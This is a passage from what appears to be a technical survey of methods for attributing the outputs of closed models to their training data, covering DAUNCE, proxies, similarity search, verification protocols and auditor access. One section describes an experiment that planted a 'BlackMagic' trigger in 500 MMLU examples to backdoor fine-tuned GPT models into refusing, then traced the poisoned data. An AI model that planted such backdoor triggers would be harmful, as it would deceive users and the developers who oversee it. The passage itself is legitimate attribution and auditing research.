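The original proof does not cover this version. It ignores the choice of subsets and gets all its randomness from the term that the closed version drops. A similar argument still works under stricter conditions. Suppose the target is at a minimum, so that the gradients average to zero over the whole training set. They do not average to zero over a random subset, so a copy trained on a fraction $r$ of the data settles somewhere slightly different. For a large training set with $F = H$, the covariance becomes

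$$\text{Cov}(L_i,L_j) \approx \frac{1-r}{r\,n}\; g_i^\top H^{-1} g_j,$$

which is again proportional to the influence function.

This requires each copy to train until it settles, but Pan and colleagues trained theirs for only one epoch. A short run barely moves the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so those directions contribute little to the covariance. In the extreme case of one small step, $F$ takes the place of $H^{-1}$. The scores in the three-point model are then proportional to 5 for *a*, 4 for *b* and −9 for *c*, so *b* gets nearly as much credit as *a* even though removing *b* changes nothing.

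With full training on subsets of two points, the closed version ranks the points correctly.

| Copy trained on | Loss on *a* | Loss on *b* | Loss on *c* | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| *a* and *c* | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| *b* and *c* | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Covariance with test loss | 23.6 | −6.75 | −16.9 | |

A point's loss is high only on the copy that left it out, so its covariance depends on whether that copy also did badly on the test point. Feldman and Zhang made a similar comparison between networks trained with and without an example. An outsider knows which examples went into each copy, so they could make that comparison directly.

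Real copies differ from these because every copy of a closed model starts from a target that has already trained on all the examples, so "leaving out" an example only means not repeating it. The linear model's final weights don't depend on its starting point once it trains to a new minimum, but a large network's weights probably still do after one more epoch. If the first round of fine-tuning changed the network permanently, none of the copies will show what the network would be like without that change.

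### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Pan and colleagues measured the LDS for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, using 200 copies of the model, each trained on 30 per cent of the data. The full version reached 0.124 with covariance and 0.130 with correlation, which divides the covariance by the spread of each loss. Dividing by the spread keeps examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking, and they used correlation in their other experiments. The full version beat TRAK and LoGra, which compresses the gradients of each layer, and roughly matched EK-FAC. The closed version scored only slightly lower.

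These results are good only relative to a weak baseline, because Pan and colleagues ran TRAK on a single model. Park and colleagues got 0.355 from TRAK with 100 models on the same architecture and dataset. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the gap is approximate, but it is large enough to matter because Pan and colleagues' own method trains 200 model copies.

More copies help up to a point. Pan and colleagues fitted the LDS for $K$ copies with the curve

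$$0.16\,\big(1 - e^{-0.085K}\big),$$

which gives 0.09 for ten copies, 0.13 for twenty and 0.158 for fifty. A customer who pays for each copy would gain almost nothing beyond fifty. Random error in the covariances keeps shrinking as copies are added, so the ceiling must come from something else, such as the short training runs or seed noise in the test itself. The curve also predicts 0.16 for 200 copies, well above the reported 0.130, and Pan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

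The larger quantitative tests of DAUNCE used the full version. In one, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics problems and copied 100 times, and up to 3,000 of the highest-scoring problems were removed. After retraining, the model failed more of the questions it had previously solved than when LoGra chose which problems to remove. In the other, which used Llama-3.1-8B and a set of instructions, DAUNCE was slightly behind LoGra when 5,000 examples were removed and ahead for larger removals. Neither test shows how the closed version performs on language models.

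### The test on OpenAI's models

For closed models, Pan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. To plant a backdoor, they inserted the word "BlackMagic" into 500 of 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced the answers to those 500 with a fixed refusal. A model fine-tuned on all 5,000 refused to answer when the word appeared. They then made 50 copies of it, trained each further on 512 randomly chosen examples, and looked for the training examples that caused the refusals.

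The top examples for these refusals consistently included planted ones. For questions without the trigger, the top examples were similar in meaning to the question. The paper shows a few randomly chosen cases and gives no count of how many of the 500 the method found, so the result is only qualitative. The task is also easy, because the planted examples share a rare trigger word with the question and an ordinary text search would have found all of them.

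Finding the planted group is also much easier than ranking its members. All 500 examples train the same behaviour, so their losses should move together regardless of which ones a copy was trained on. A single example's score is much noisier. With 50 copies, the correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about 0.14, and the highest of 5,000 such correlations would typically be close to 0.5 by chance.

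The 50 fine-tuning jobs processed 25,600 examples in total, about five passes through the dataset. Recording the losses takes more requests, 250,000 in total, because every example needs a loss on every copy. Each loss also requires token probabilities, which providers increasingly withhold. The scores cover only the customer's own fine-tuning data, because nobody outside the provider can draw subsets of the pretraining data.

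For models that accept only queries, Pan and colleagues replace fine-tuning with prompt adaptation. For each random subset of examples, the BDPL algorithm uses the returned probabilities to search for a 50-token prompt that improves the model's answers on that subset. Running it for 20 epochs on 512 examples takes at least 10,240 evaluations per prompt, or 512,000 for 50 prompts. The derivation does not apply because the weights never change. The covariance measures which examples become easier under the same prompts, which may reflect a shared topic or format even if neither example influenced the other during training. Pan and colleagues report no LDS for this version.

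### Training on the output to be explained

A customer with only a few outputs to explain could reverse the procedure. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) proposes training the model on the test example and recording how its losses on the training examples change. The influence function gives some reason to expect this to work, because swapping the two gradients in $g_i^\top H^{-1} g_j$ does not change the result. But after a single small step, the change in loss is the gradient product that TracIn uses, with no correction for curvature.

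Through a fine-tuning interface, this would take one job per output and, for 5,000 examples, about 10,000 loss measurements in total, half before training and half after. DAUNCE needs 250,000 measurements but can reuse its copies for any number of outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) develops the idea by tuning one copy towards an output and another away from it, then comparing their losses on the training data. Its scores agreed strongly with the effects of retraining from scratch. A customer could train a closed model towards an output, but training it away from one means raising the loss on that output, which ordinary fine-tuning services are not designed to do.

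### Putting the data in the prompt

An experiment that takes less compute is to show the model a training example in its prompt. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* scores each example by the share of test questions whose correct answer becomes more probable when the example is in the prompt. The researchers compared this score with gradient products on two open models. The test questions were always instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores for different kinds of candidate data.

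| Candidate examples | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Questions about a given document | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Questions without a document | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The two methods agreed well only when the candidates were of the same kind as the test questions. To find out why, the researchers also trained each model for one step on each candidate. The effect of this step correlated with the gradient product at 0.57 to 0.88 for every kind of data. The disagreement therefore came from assuming that reading an example has the same effect as training on it, not from the gradient approximation. An auditor who used the reading method to trace an answer to pretraining text would learn almost nothing about gradient influence.

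In *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) attribute a model's answers to whole datasets instead of single examples. They assume that if a model has already learned from a dataset, adding that dataset to the prompt should change its answers very little. A small change is therefore evidence that the dataset contributed, whereas in the previous method the evidence is a large improvement.

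A dataset is too long for a prompt, so a search system retrieves the three passages closest to each question. Fotouhi and colleagues' first method measures how similar the model's answers are with and without these passages. It repeats this for combinations of datasets and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each dataset adds to the others. Their second method treats the model as a mixture of a general model and one specialised model per dataset:

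$$p(y\mid q) = \pi_0 p_0 + \pi_1 p_1 + \dots + \pi_K p_K.$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is the contribution of dataset $k$. Adding passages from that dataset is supposed to reduce the weights of the other specialised models to zero, which leaves $\pi_0 p_0 + (1-\pi_0)p_k$.

Only the left-hand sides are observable. Each question adds $K+1$ observed probabilities and $K+1$ unknown ones, and the $K$ independent weights are also unknown, so there are always $K$ more unknowns than equations, however many questions the outsider asks. Fotouhi and colleagues choose among the many solutions by favouring equal weights and unknown probabilities near one half, so the contributions depend partly on these preferences.

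The experiment tested GPT-4 and three open models on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. The candidate datasets were BoolQ's own passages and five collections of Wikipedia articles on subjects such as chemistry and law. BoolQ ranked first for all four models, with a Shapley value of 0.48 to 0.59 and a mixture weight of 0.59 to 0.62. But BoolQ's passages were selected to answer those questions, so any measure of relevance would rank them first, whether or not the model had trained on them. The nearly identical weights across the four models also suggest that the method measures the datasets themselves rather than what each model trained on.

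TRAK also ranked BoolQ first for the two open models on which Fotouhi and colleagues ran it, but it gave chemistry a negative score where their methods gave it a weight of about 0.1. They interpret their results inconsistently. They take the small change in GPT-4's answers when they added BoolQ as a sign of earlier exposure, but they take the large change in Bloomz's answers as a sign of BoolQ's influence. They acknowledge that their datasets only stand in for the real training data and that the method still needs testing against retrained models.

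### Similar text and similar images

The substitute that takes the least compute looks for training examples that resemble the output, without using the target model. Word-matching formulas such as BM25 count shared words and give rare ones more weight. Embedding models turn each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together even if they share few words. Both methods give the same scores for every target model trained on the same data.

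Schoenegger and Roth tested how closely such scores agree with gradient scores. Four of their 12 methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate embedding models and three used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible. They also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Among pairs of methods from different groups, only those that matched word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65 per cent. The pattern was stable across models, so choosing a better target model would not make text similarity an adequate substitute for gradients.

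Even 65 per cent may overstate the useful agreement, because Schoenegger and Roth let the prediction reverse the first method's order separately for each test example. Plain gradient products predicted the pairwise order of Hessian-corrected scores well, although the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was negligible. This can happen if the orders match for some test examples and are reversed for others. An outsider without the second method's scores wouldn't know when to reverse the ranking.

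Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that different methods considered closest. Word matching often picked up repeated instructions and prompt templates. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples with a similar structure or kind of answer. They conclude that anyone who needs a replacement that takes less compute should choose another method from the same group. They did not retrain any models, so their results show that the methods disagree but not which is right.

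Text search can find the documents that taught a model a fact when gradient methods miss them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Only the documents that stated a fact could have taught it. BM25, a text search method, found these documents reliably because the function names were unique, while most gradient methods failed. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Comparing the model's internal states worked poorly throughout.

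Yu and colleagues traced the failure to how gradient methods score documents. The usual loss gives almost no gradient for a word the model already predicts with confidence, even if that word states the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes the little that remains. They switched to a loss based on the odds of each word and counted only the highest-scoring words. For six methods, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Together, the changes also helped in a retraining test on real facts, where removing EK-FAC's top documents cut accuracy by 46 per cent instead of 30.

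Word matching loses its advantage when the wording no longer identifies the source. *DATE-LM* (2025) consistently altered the labels in its training data so that shared words were less informative, and gradient methods then beat both BM25 and similarity of internal states. Text search is therefore most useful for tracing a distinctive name or phrase, and least useful for explaining a general habit such as the misalignment caused by bad advice.

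For images, similarity can come close to the accuracy of gradient methods. In *FrED*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026) combine image embeddings with a knowledge graph, a network of facts about each painting's artist, style and period. A painting scores high if it looks like the output and has unusual features, and its score rises further if the graph links it to the output. They tested this on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on paintings in two styles. The table gives the LDS for real validation images and generated ones, with the better of two settings for each gradient method. CLIP is a widely used embedding model, and D-TRAK and DAS are gradient methods designed for diffusion models.

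| Method | Needs the model | LDS, real images | LDS, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | No | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| FrED | No | 0.291 | 0.213 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.273 | 0.200 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.324 | 0.265 |
| DAS | Yes | 0.408 | 0.323 |

FrED slightly outperformed TRAK without using the model, and its LDS was about 67 to 70 per cent of the best gradient method's. Much of what the LDS measures must therefore be predictable from the images alone. But the result depended heavily on the choice of embedding model and on raising the similarities to the tenth power, which concentrates the credit on a few paintings. CLIP similarity, which was an equally plausible choice beforehand, scored less than a third as high as FrED on real images and about two fifths as high on generated ones. An outsider has no retrained copies of the target model to use in finding the better settings.

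A similarity model can also learn from gradients. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce a language model's gradient rankings. Scoring a document then only requires comparing two vectors. This was 35 times faster than computing gradients on the target and 18 times faster than using the smallest comparable proxy. With a closed target, the gradient rankings used to train the encoder would have to come from an open proxy, and the encoder would learn the proxy's mistakes too.

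### Valuing data for any model

Some buyers and sellers want a price that does not depend on one model. In *LAVA*, Just and Kang (2023) value training data without choosing a learning algorithm, because a data marketplace often has to set prices before the buyer has decided what to train. They found that leaving out the algorithm also helped detect low-quality data and made the calculation orders of magnitude faster. *ALinFiK* (2025) proposes that, before training begins, a third party estimate how much each text would improve a language model. The developer could then buy only the most useful texts and pay their providers accordingly.

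These valuations estimate how useful data could be to a future model, while attribution estimates how the data affected an existing one. A rare photograph may be valuable to most developers but have no effect on a particular generated picture. A mislabelled photograph with a low market value may also be the main cause of one model's mistake.

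## Proxies and scores supplied by the model's owner

The methods described so far assume no help from the target's owner. An owner might want to help, for example to pay contributors or satisfy a regulator, without publishing the weights. It could release a small proxy made from the target, publish scores it has computed itself, or let auditors work with the weights under supervision. The owner's proxy could be better than any that outsiders can train, because the owner has the weights needed to match the target's gradients. Matching the target's outputs did little to improve a proxy's scores.

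### Compressing the target

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, by Chen, Qi and colleagues, presents IProX, a method for deriving a smaller proxy from a language model. They designed it for teams that have the model's weights and want to reduce the compute needed for gradients. IProX first compresses the model's weight matrices, then trains the compressed model to reproduce the original model's gradients.

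The compression relies on a property of gradients that Ran and colleagues used for the output layer, and which holds in every layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h(z)$ by a weight matrix $W$. Backpropagation gives the layer an error $\delta(z)$, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for $W$ is $\delta(z)h(z)^\top$, so the product of two examples' gradients splits into two factors:

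$$\nabla_W\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_W\ell(z') = \big(\delta(z)\cdot\delta(z')\big)\,\big(h(z)\cdot h(z')\big).$$

A text's gradient is a sum of such terms, one per token. A proxy that gets either factor wrong will give wrong scores.

Low-rank compression replaces $W$ with $\hat W = AB$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 1,024, the two matrices together hold half as many numbers as $W$. The standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the $\hat W$ whose entries are closest to those of $W$. Chen and colleagues tested low-rank compression on a four-layer network with synthetic data. Under mild compression the loss stayed fairly stable, but the rank correlation between the TracIn scores of the compressed and original networks fell much faster.

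IProX therefore gives more weight to the parts of $W$ that matter for influence. To first order, compression changes the loss on an example by $\delta(z)^\top(\hat W - W)\,h(z)$. If the errors and inputs are independent, minimising the average square of this change amounts to solving

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \big\|\,C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,C_h^{1/2}\,\big\|_F^2 .$$

The difference $W-\hat W$ is the error introduced by compression. $C_h$ is the average of $h h^\top$ over a sample of examples, and is large in the directions where the layer's inputs are usually large. $C_\delta$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, and is large in the directions where the loss is most sensitive to the layer's output. $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The solution is to decompose the weighted matrix $C_\delta^{1/2}WC_h^{1/2}$, keep its largest components and undo the weighting.

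For example, let $W$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and let the rank be 1, so only one entry can be kept. The standard technique keeps the 3. Suppose that in the two directions the inputs have typical sizes of 0.2 and 1, and the errors have typical sizes of 0.5 and 1. The weighted entries are then 0.5 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.3 and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so IProX keeps the 1.

The objective limits changes in the loss. The proof that it also limits changes in influence assumes that the angle between $\delta(z)$ and $(W-\hat W)h(z)$ is well away from 90 degrees for almost every example. This is a strong assumption and may often fail, because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a layer with thousands of outputs. The compression could then change an example's gradient while leaving its loss almost the same.

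The weighting also depends on the attribution method. For influence functions, the objective derived in the paper's appendix uses $C_\delta^{-1/2}$ and $C_h^{-1/2}$ instead, because the inverse Hessian magnifies directions in which inputs and errors are small. In the example, the weighted entries become 30 and 1, so the compression now keeps the 3. An owner would have to decide which attribution method the proxy is for.

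### Aligning the gradients

Compression errors build up from layer to layer, so IProX trains the compressed model further. Let $G$ be the target's gradient for $W$ on a batch of examples. By the chain rule, a proxy with $\hat W = AB$ should have the gradient $GB^\top$ for $A$ and $A^\top G$ for $B$. The first term of the training loss measures how much the proxy's actual gradients differ in direction from these, averaged over the compressed layers. A second term, with a small weight, keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the target's, as in distillation.

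With the full method and a medium-sized proxy for Llama 3.2 3B, the selected data gave a score of 39.8 on TyDiQA, a multilingual question test. The score was 39.0 without the output term, 36.4 without any alignment, and 34.5 with standard compression instead of weighted compression. The same changes moved the MMLU score by less than half a point.

### How well the proxies selected data

Chen and colleagues mainly tested IProX on data selection. They scored each example in Dolly, a collection of instructions with answers, by its gradient similarity to a few examples from each test, then fine-tuned the target on the highest-scoring 5 per cent. The table gives the average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, and each proxy's size in billions of weights.

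| Target | Target's own gradients | Ready-made proxy | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1) | 47.54 (1.3) | 48.97 (2.5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1) | 45.65 (1.6) | 47.06 (3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7) | 64.18 (1.5) | 65.32 (3.1) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5) | 60.43 (3.3) | 61.62 (5.8) |

For Qwen3-4B, the IProX proxy with 1.5 billion weights beat a ready-made model with 1.7 billion by only 0.37 points. Xia and colleagues saw some scores on these tests vary by about 2 points between runs, and the IProX results have no error bars. For the other three targets, even the smallest IProX proxy was larger than the ready-made model, so size may explain part of IProX's lead. Still, IProX scored higher for all four targets, and for both of the targets tested with influence functions instead of TracIn, unless the proxy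 was very small. IProX therefore probably has a modest advantage.

Chen and colleagues report that IProX cut computation on Llama 3.2 by more than half. Scoring with the full model took about 90 minutes on one GH200 chip. Building an IProX proxy and scoring with it took 43 to 51 minutes, so only the smaller proxies more than halved the running time. Scoring with the ready-made model took about 40 minutes.

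These results are weak evidence of attribution accuracy. The largest proxies selected better data than three of the four targets did, but a proxy that reproduced its target's scores exactly would have selected the same data. Something other than fidelity, possibly chance, must have helped the largest proxies. The only direct comparison with a target's scores comes from the small synthetic network, and there is no LDS for any IProX proxy. Kachler and colleagues left IProX out of their comparison because its scores tracked the target's too poorly. But they give no figure, and they used LoRA gradients, while IProX imitates gradients for the full weight matrices.

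### What a released proxy would reveal

Chen and colleagues did not test giving such a proxy to outsiders, and an owner would have good reason to hesitate. IProX leaves the embedding and output layers uncompressed, so a released proxy would contain exact copies of both. Its other layers approximate the target's, and it is trained to imitate the target's outputs. The recipient would get a working, somewhat weaker version of the model, with about two fifths to four fifths as many weights, and might use it instead of paying for the original.

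Stronger compression would reveal less about the owner's model, but it also makes the proxy worse. When IProX removed 90 per cent of the compressible weights from Llama 3.2 3B, the average score dropped to 46.67, below that of the ready-made model.

The same conflict arises in offsite-tuning, a way to fine-tune a model when its owner won't share the model and the data's owner won't share the data. The model's owner sends the data's owner a few trainable layers, called adapters, and a compressed version of the layers in between, called the emulator. The data's owner trains the adapters and returns them, and the model's owner plugs them into the original model. According to *Offsite-Tuning* (2023), the emulator should provide "rough gradient directions" but "must not be too precise", because a precise emulator would reveal information about the original model.

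Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, turned this conflict into a formula. For a change $\Delta$ to a layer's weights, they minimise

$$\|H\Delta\|_1 - \lambda\,\nabla\ell\cdot\Delta .$$

The first term estimates how much the change disturbs the gradients, and the second estimates how much it raises the loss. The emulator should keep its gradients but otherwise perform worse. This largely worked on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The emulator averaged 27.3 on eight tests, compared with 42.5 for the original. Adapters trained on the emulator raised the original's average to 49.8, compared with 49.9 from fine-tuning it directly.

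An emulator of this kind might not be good enough for attribution. Fine-tuning only needs the average gradient of a few layers to be roughly right, while attribution compares the gradients of individual examples throughout the network. A model with much worse outputs also has different errors $\delta$, which are one of the two factors in every gradient product. The emulator also gives the model's owner only limited protection. After fine-tuning, the emulator alone scored 45.0, more than the original model scored before fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues measure privacy by such performance gaps and do not test whether someone could reconstruct the missing weights.

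An owner who answers requests for gradients risks letting users copy the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) studied gradients with respect to the input, which some services offer as explanations. For a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$, this gradient is $w$, so one query reveals the whole model. For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, the number of queries needed grows only as $h\log h$, under certain assumptions about the weights. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, ten gradient queries were enough to copy a digit classifier to 95 per cent accuracy, while copying it from its labels took 1,000. Attribution uses gradients with respect to the weights, which would probably reveal at least as much because they contain the inputs and errors of every layer.

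An owner could also release a small text encoder like the one Kachler and colleagues train to reproduce a target model's gradient rankings. The encoder contains none of the target's weights. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 harmless ones, it scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for the target's gradients and 0.54 for the same encoder without the special training. But it works only on the kinds of text it was trained on, so outsiders could use it only on data the owner had chosen to cover. An encoder trained on instructions had a rank correlation with the target's scores of 0.60 on other instructions and 0.06 on web pages.

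### Scores computed by the owner

Publishing scores reveals much less than publishing a model, and scores computed on the target model lose no accuracy compared with full access. But outsiders have to trust the owner, who may also be paying the contributors. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed for simple classifiers that a dishonest owner can manipulate the scores by changing how they train the model.

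An auditor can also test for scores that an owner has made up. In logistic regression with $d$ input features, every influence score is a weighted sum of the $d$ entries in a test gradient, with fixed weights. If the auditor submits more than $d$ test examples, the scores for the extra ones must be linear combinations of the scores for the others, so the table of scores has a rank of at most $d$. A table of invented numbers almost certainly has a higher rank. The auditor doesn't need access to the training data to run this test.

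This test catches only careless cheating, because the owner can double all of a favoured contributor's scores without changing the rank of the score matrix. For a neural network, $d$ is the number of weights, so the auditor of a large model would need billions of test examples.

### Checking scores by retraining

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) offers a much stronger guarantee. It considers an owner with a lot of computing power and a checker with little, both of whom have the training set and the training recipe. As with datamodels, scores are good if adding them up over a random subset of the data predicts how a model trained on that subset will behave.

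The checker could train models on random subsets and measure the average squared error of these predictions. The number of models needed for a given precision does not depend on the size of the training set. But the error alone doesn't reveal cheating. An owner that pays in proportion to the scores could halve its payments by halving every score. The predictions would get worse, but the checker would not know how good they could have been.

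The checker therefore needs to know the smallest error that any set of scores could achieve. There is a way to estimate this without finding the best scores. Write a subset as a list $x$, with 1 for each example it includes and −1 for each one it leaves out, and let $f(x)$ be the output of the model trained on it. Make a second subset $x'$ by redrawing each entry of $x$ with probability $1-\rho$. Averaged over many such pairs,

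$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(x')\big] = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots$$

$B_0$ is the square of the average output, $B_1$ is the variation due to individual examples, $B_2$ is the variation due to pairs, and so on. Additive scores can capture only $B_1$, so the smallest possible error is the sum of the later terms. The checker estimates the average at a few values of $\rho$, fits a curve, and subtracts $B_0$ and $B_1$ from the value at $\rho = 1$.

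Suppose there are two training examples and the output is $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2$. The best scores are 1 and 0, with an error of 0.25. The curve $\rho + \rho^2/4$ equals 1.25 at $\rho = 1$, and subtracting $B_1 = 1$ gives the same 0.25. If the owner halves the scores, the error rises to 0.5, and the checker can see that this is higher than 0.25.

Estimating the smallest error to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ training runs, up to a constant factor, and the owner does most of them:

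1. The checker sends the owner a list of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ subsets, each with a random seed, and secretly marks about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them.
2. The owner trains a model on every subset and returns all the weights, together with its scores.
3. The checker retrains the marked models and stops if any of them differs from the owner's version.
4. The checker estimates the smallest possible error from the owner's models, trains about $1/\varepsilon^2$ more models to measure the error of the owner's scores, and accepts the scores if the two are close.

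If both sides follow the protocol and the owner's scores are optimal, the checker accepts them with high probability. The checker will rarely accept scores whose error exceeds the smallest possible error by more than $\varepsilon$, no matter how the owner cheats or how much computing power it has. A spot check will probably catch an owner that fakes many of the models, and faking only a few barely affects the estimate.

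The guarantee limits the total error across all scores, so a single contributor's score can still be far off. If each subset includes half the data on average, the excess error equals the sum of the squared differences between the owner's scores and the best ones. For outputs between −1 and 1, the squares of the best scores sum to at most 1, so with 10,000 examples a typical score is at most 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the owner could add 0.1 to a friend's score, at least ten times a typical score, and stay within the limit. The checker needs about 10,000 training runs even at this tolerance, ignoring constants. Ruling out errors as large as a typical score would take an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001 and about 100 million runs.

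An honest owner could also fail. Karchmer and colleagues point out that scores from an approximate method, such as influence functions, may be too far from the best ones to pass. This seems likely when $\varepsilon$ is small, because most gradient methods have a low LDS.

The protocol also requires more openness than the owner of a closed model would accept, because the checker has to hold the training data and receives the weights of many models trained on large parts of it. The protocol therefore suits an open project whose users lack the resources to compute the scores themselves, or a trusted auditor who checks the scores on behalf of others.

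### Proofs that keep the data secret

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can let one party convince others that it has carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to data marketplaces. In its example, hospitals sell patient records to a drug company through a marketplace whose operator divides the payment. The operator could quietly shift 5 per cent of the payment from a small hospital to a large client, and privacy law prevents anyone else from redoing the calculation.

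In their system, the hospitals and the buyer first publish commitments, short codes that fix their data without revealing it. The operator then publishes a proof that the scores follow from the committed data and the agreed formula. Producing the proof takes seconds to minutes, and anyone can check it in less than five seconds.

The proof takes little computation because the valuation formula is simple and doesn't involve the trained model. The formula sorts examples into buckets of similar items and calculates each example's value from the number of examples in its bucket. The results are close to those of a standard nearest-neighbour valuation, but like other model-free valuations, they can't explain what a particular model learned. According to the same paper, the nearest-neighbour formula already takes too much computation to prove at scale, and gradient or retraining methods would take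 even more.

Proving that the scores were calculated correctly also doesn't make them accurate. If the agreed formula has an LDS of 0.2, the scores will too, even with a perfect proof. For this reason, Karchmer and colleagues chose to test predictions against retrained models.

### Supervised access for auditors

An owner could instead let a few trusted people use the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. It calls for giving them access to weights, activations and gradients, and to information about development, including the data. The paper justifies this access by the stronger attacks, better interpretation and fine-tuning it allows. It does not base its case on attribution, but attribution needs the same access.

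Most outside evaluations still rely on queries, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Even access to the weights would not be enough for attribution, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors who can see a model's weights, training procedure and source code typically cannot see its training data. Like users of Gemma 4, these auditors could compute gradients but would have no list of training texts to score.

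*Frontier AI Auditing* describes two arrangements that could make owners more willing to cooperate. A clean room is an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive material with less risk of leaks. A clean team consists of people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. In a clean room, an auditor could compute scores on the target model and take out only the results.

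The auditor could also check scores that the owner has already published. Recomputing gradient scores for a random sample of training examples takes far less work than retraining, because it requires only their gradients and the owner's approximation of the Hessian. This would expose invented or altered scores, but not a weakness in the method. The most accurate methods require more than the final weights, so an access agreement should cover the finished model, saved checkpoints and the training data.

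## Checking a proxy's scores when the target cannot be retrained

An outsider cannot retrain a closed target, so they cannot measure how much accuracy a proxy loses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, proxies lost from nothing to 84 per cent of the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and an outsider can't tell from the scores alone where in that range a new proxy falls. Other checks are possible, but they are less informative than retraining. The LDS also omits things an outsider may need to know.

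### What the LDS leaves out

Because the LDS relies on retrained models, it tests how well the scores describe a training recipe, while a customer usually asks about one deployed model. Ilyas and Engstrom make the difference precise. Let $f(w)$ be the output of a model trained on dataset $w$, which varies with the seed, and $\hat f(w)$ the output that the attribution scores predict. The expected error is then

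$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

Better scores reduce only the first term. The second term, the variance due to the seed, can be large. Based on the ratios Vary and colleagues measured, the seed accounts for about 77 per cent of the variance in a single network's output on CIFAR-10, but only 16 per cent for the language model BERT on a question-answering task.

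MAGIC removes the second term by fixing the seed, which only the model's owner can do for the target. A proxy has its own seed and usually a different design, so at best it estimates the average over training runs.

One run can differ a great deal from that average. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on held-out arithmetic problems. Over stretches of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million weights, the scores predicted the effect of removing blocks very well, with an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. But when the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated between runs, with a correlation of at most 0.09.

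This may be an extreme case, because the effect of one block over a short stretch of training is tiny and probably depends on what the model has just seen. Scores in the bad-advice study agreed far better across seeds, but they measured gradient similarity to hundreds of answers at once rather than exact effects on one run.

Even full access to a model may not be enough to explain a long training run. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to the full training run of a model with 86 million weights, 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which could easily be due to chance with 12 test subsets.

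Effects with a threshold cause a different problem. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the example of eyeglasses in a collection of celebrity portraits. Many portraits include eyeglasses, so the effect of removing them is far from additive and can rise sharply once enough are gone. *Concept-TRAK* also estimates that training one text-to-image model to a barely usable standard takes about eight GPU-days, so an LDS based on 64 models would take more than 500 GPU-days.

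### Sensitivity of the finished model

Somebody who has only a finished model cannot go back and observe what each example did during training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, therefore ask how sensitive the finished model is to each example now. They train it a little further, both on all the data and without example $i$, and compare the losses on a test example $z$:

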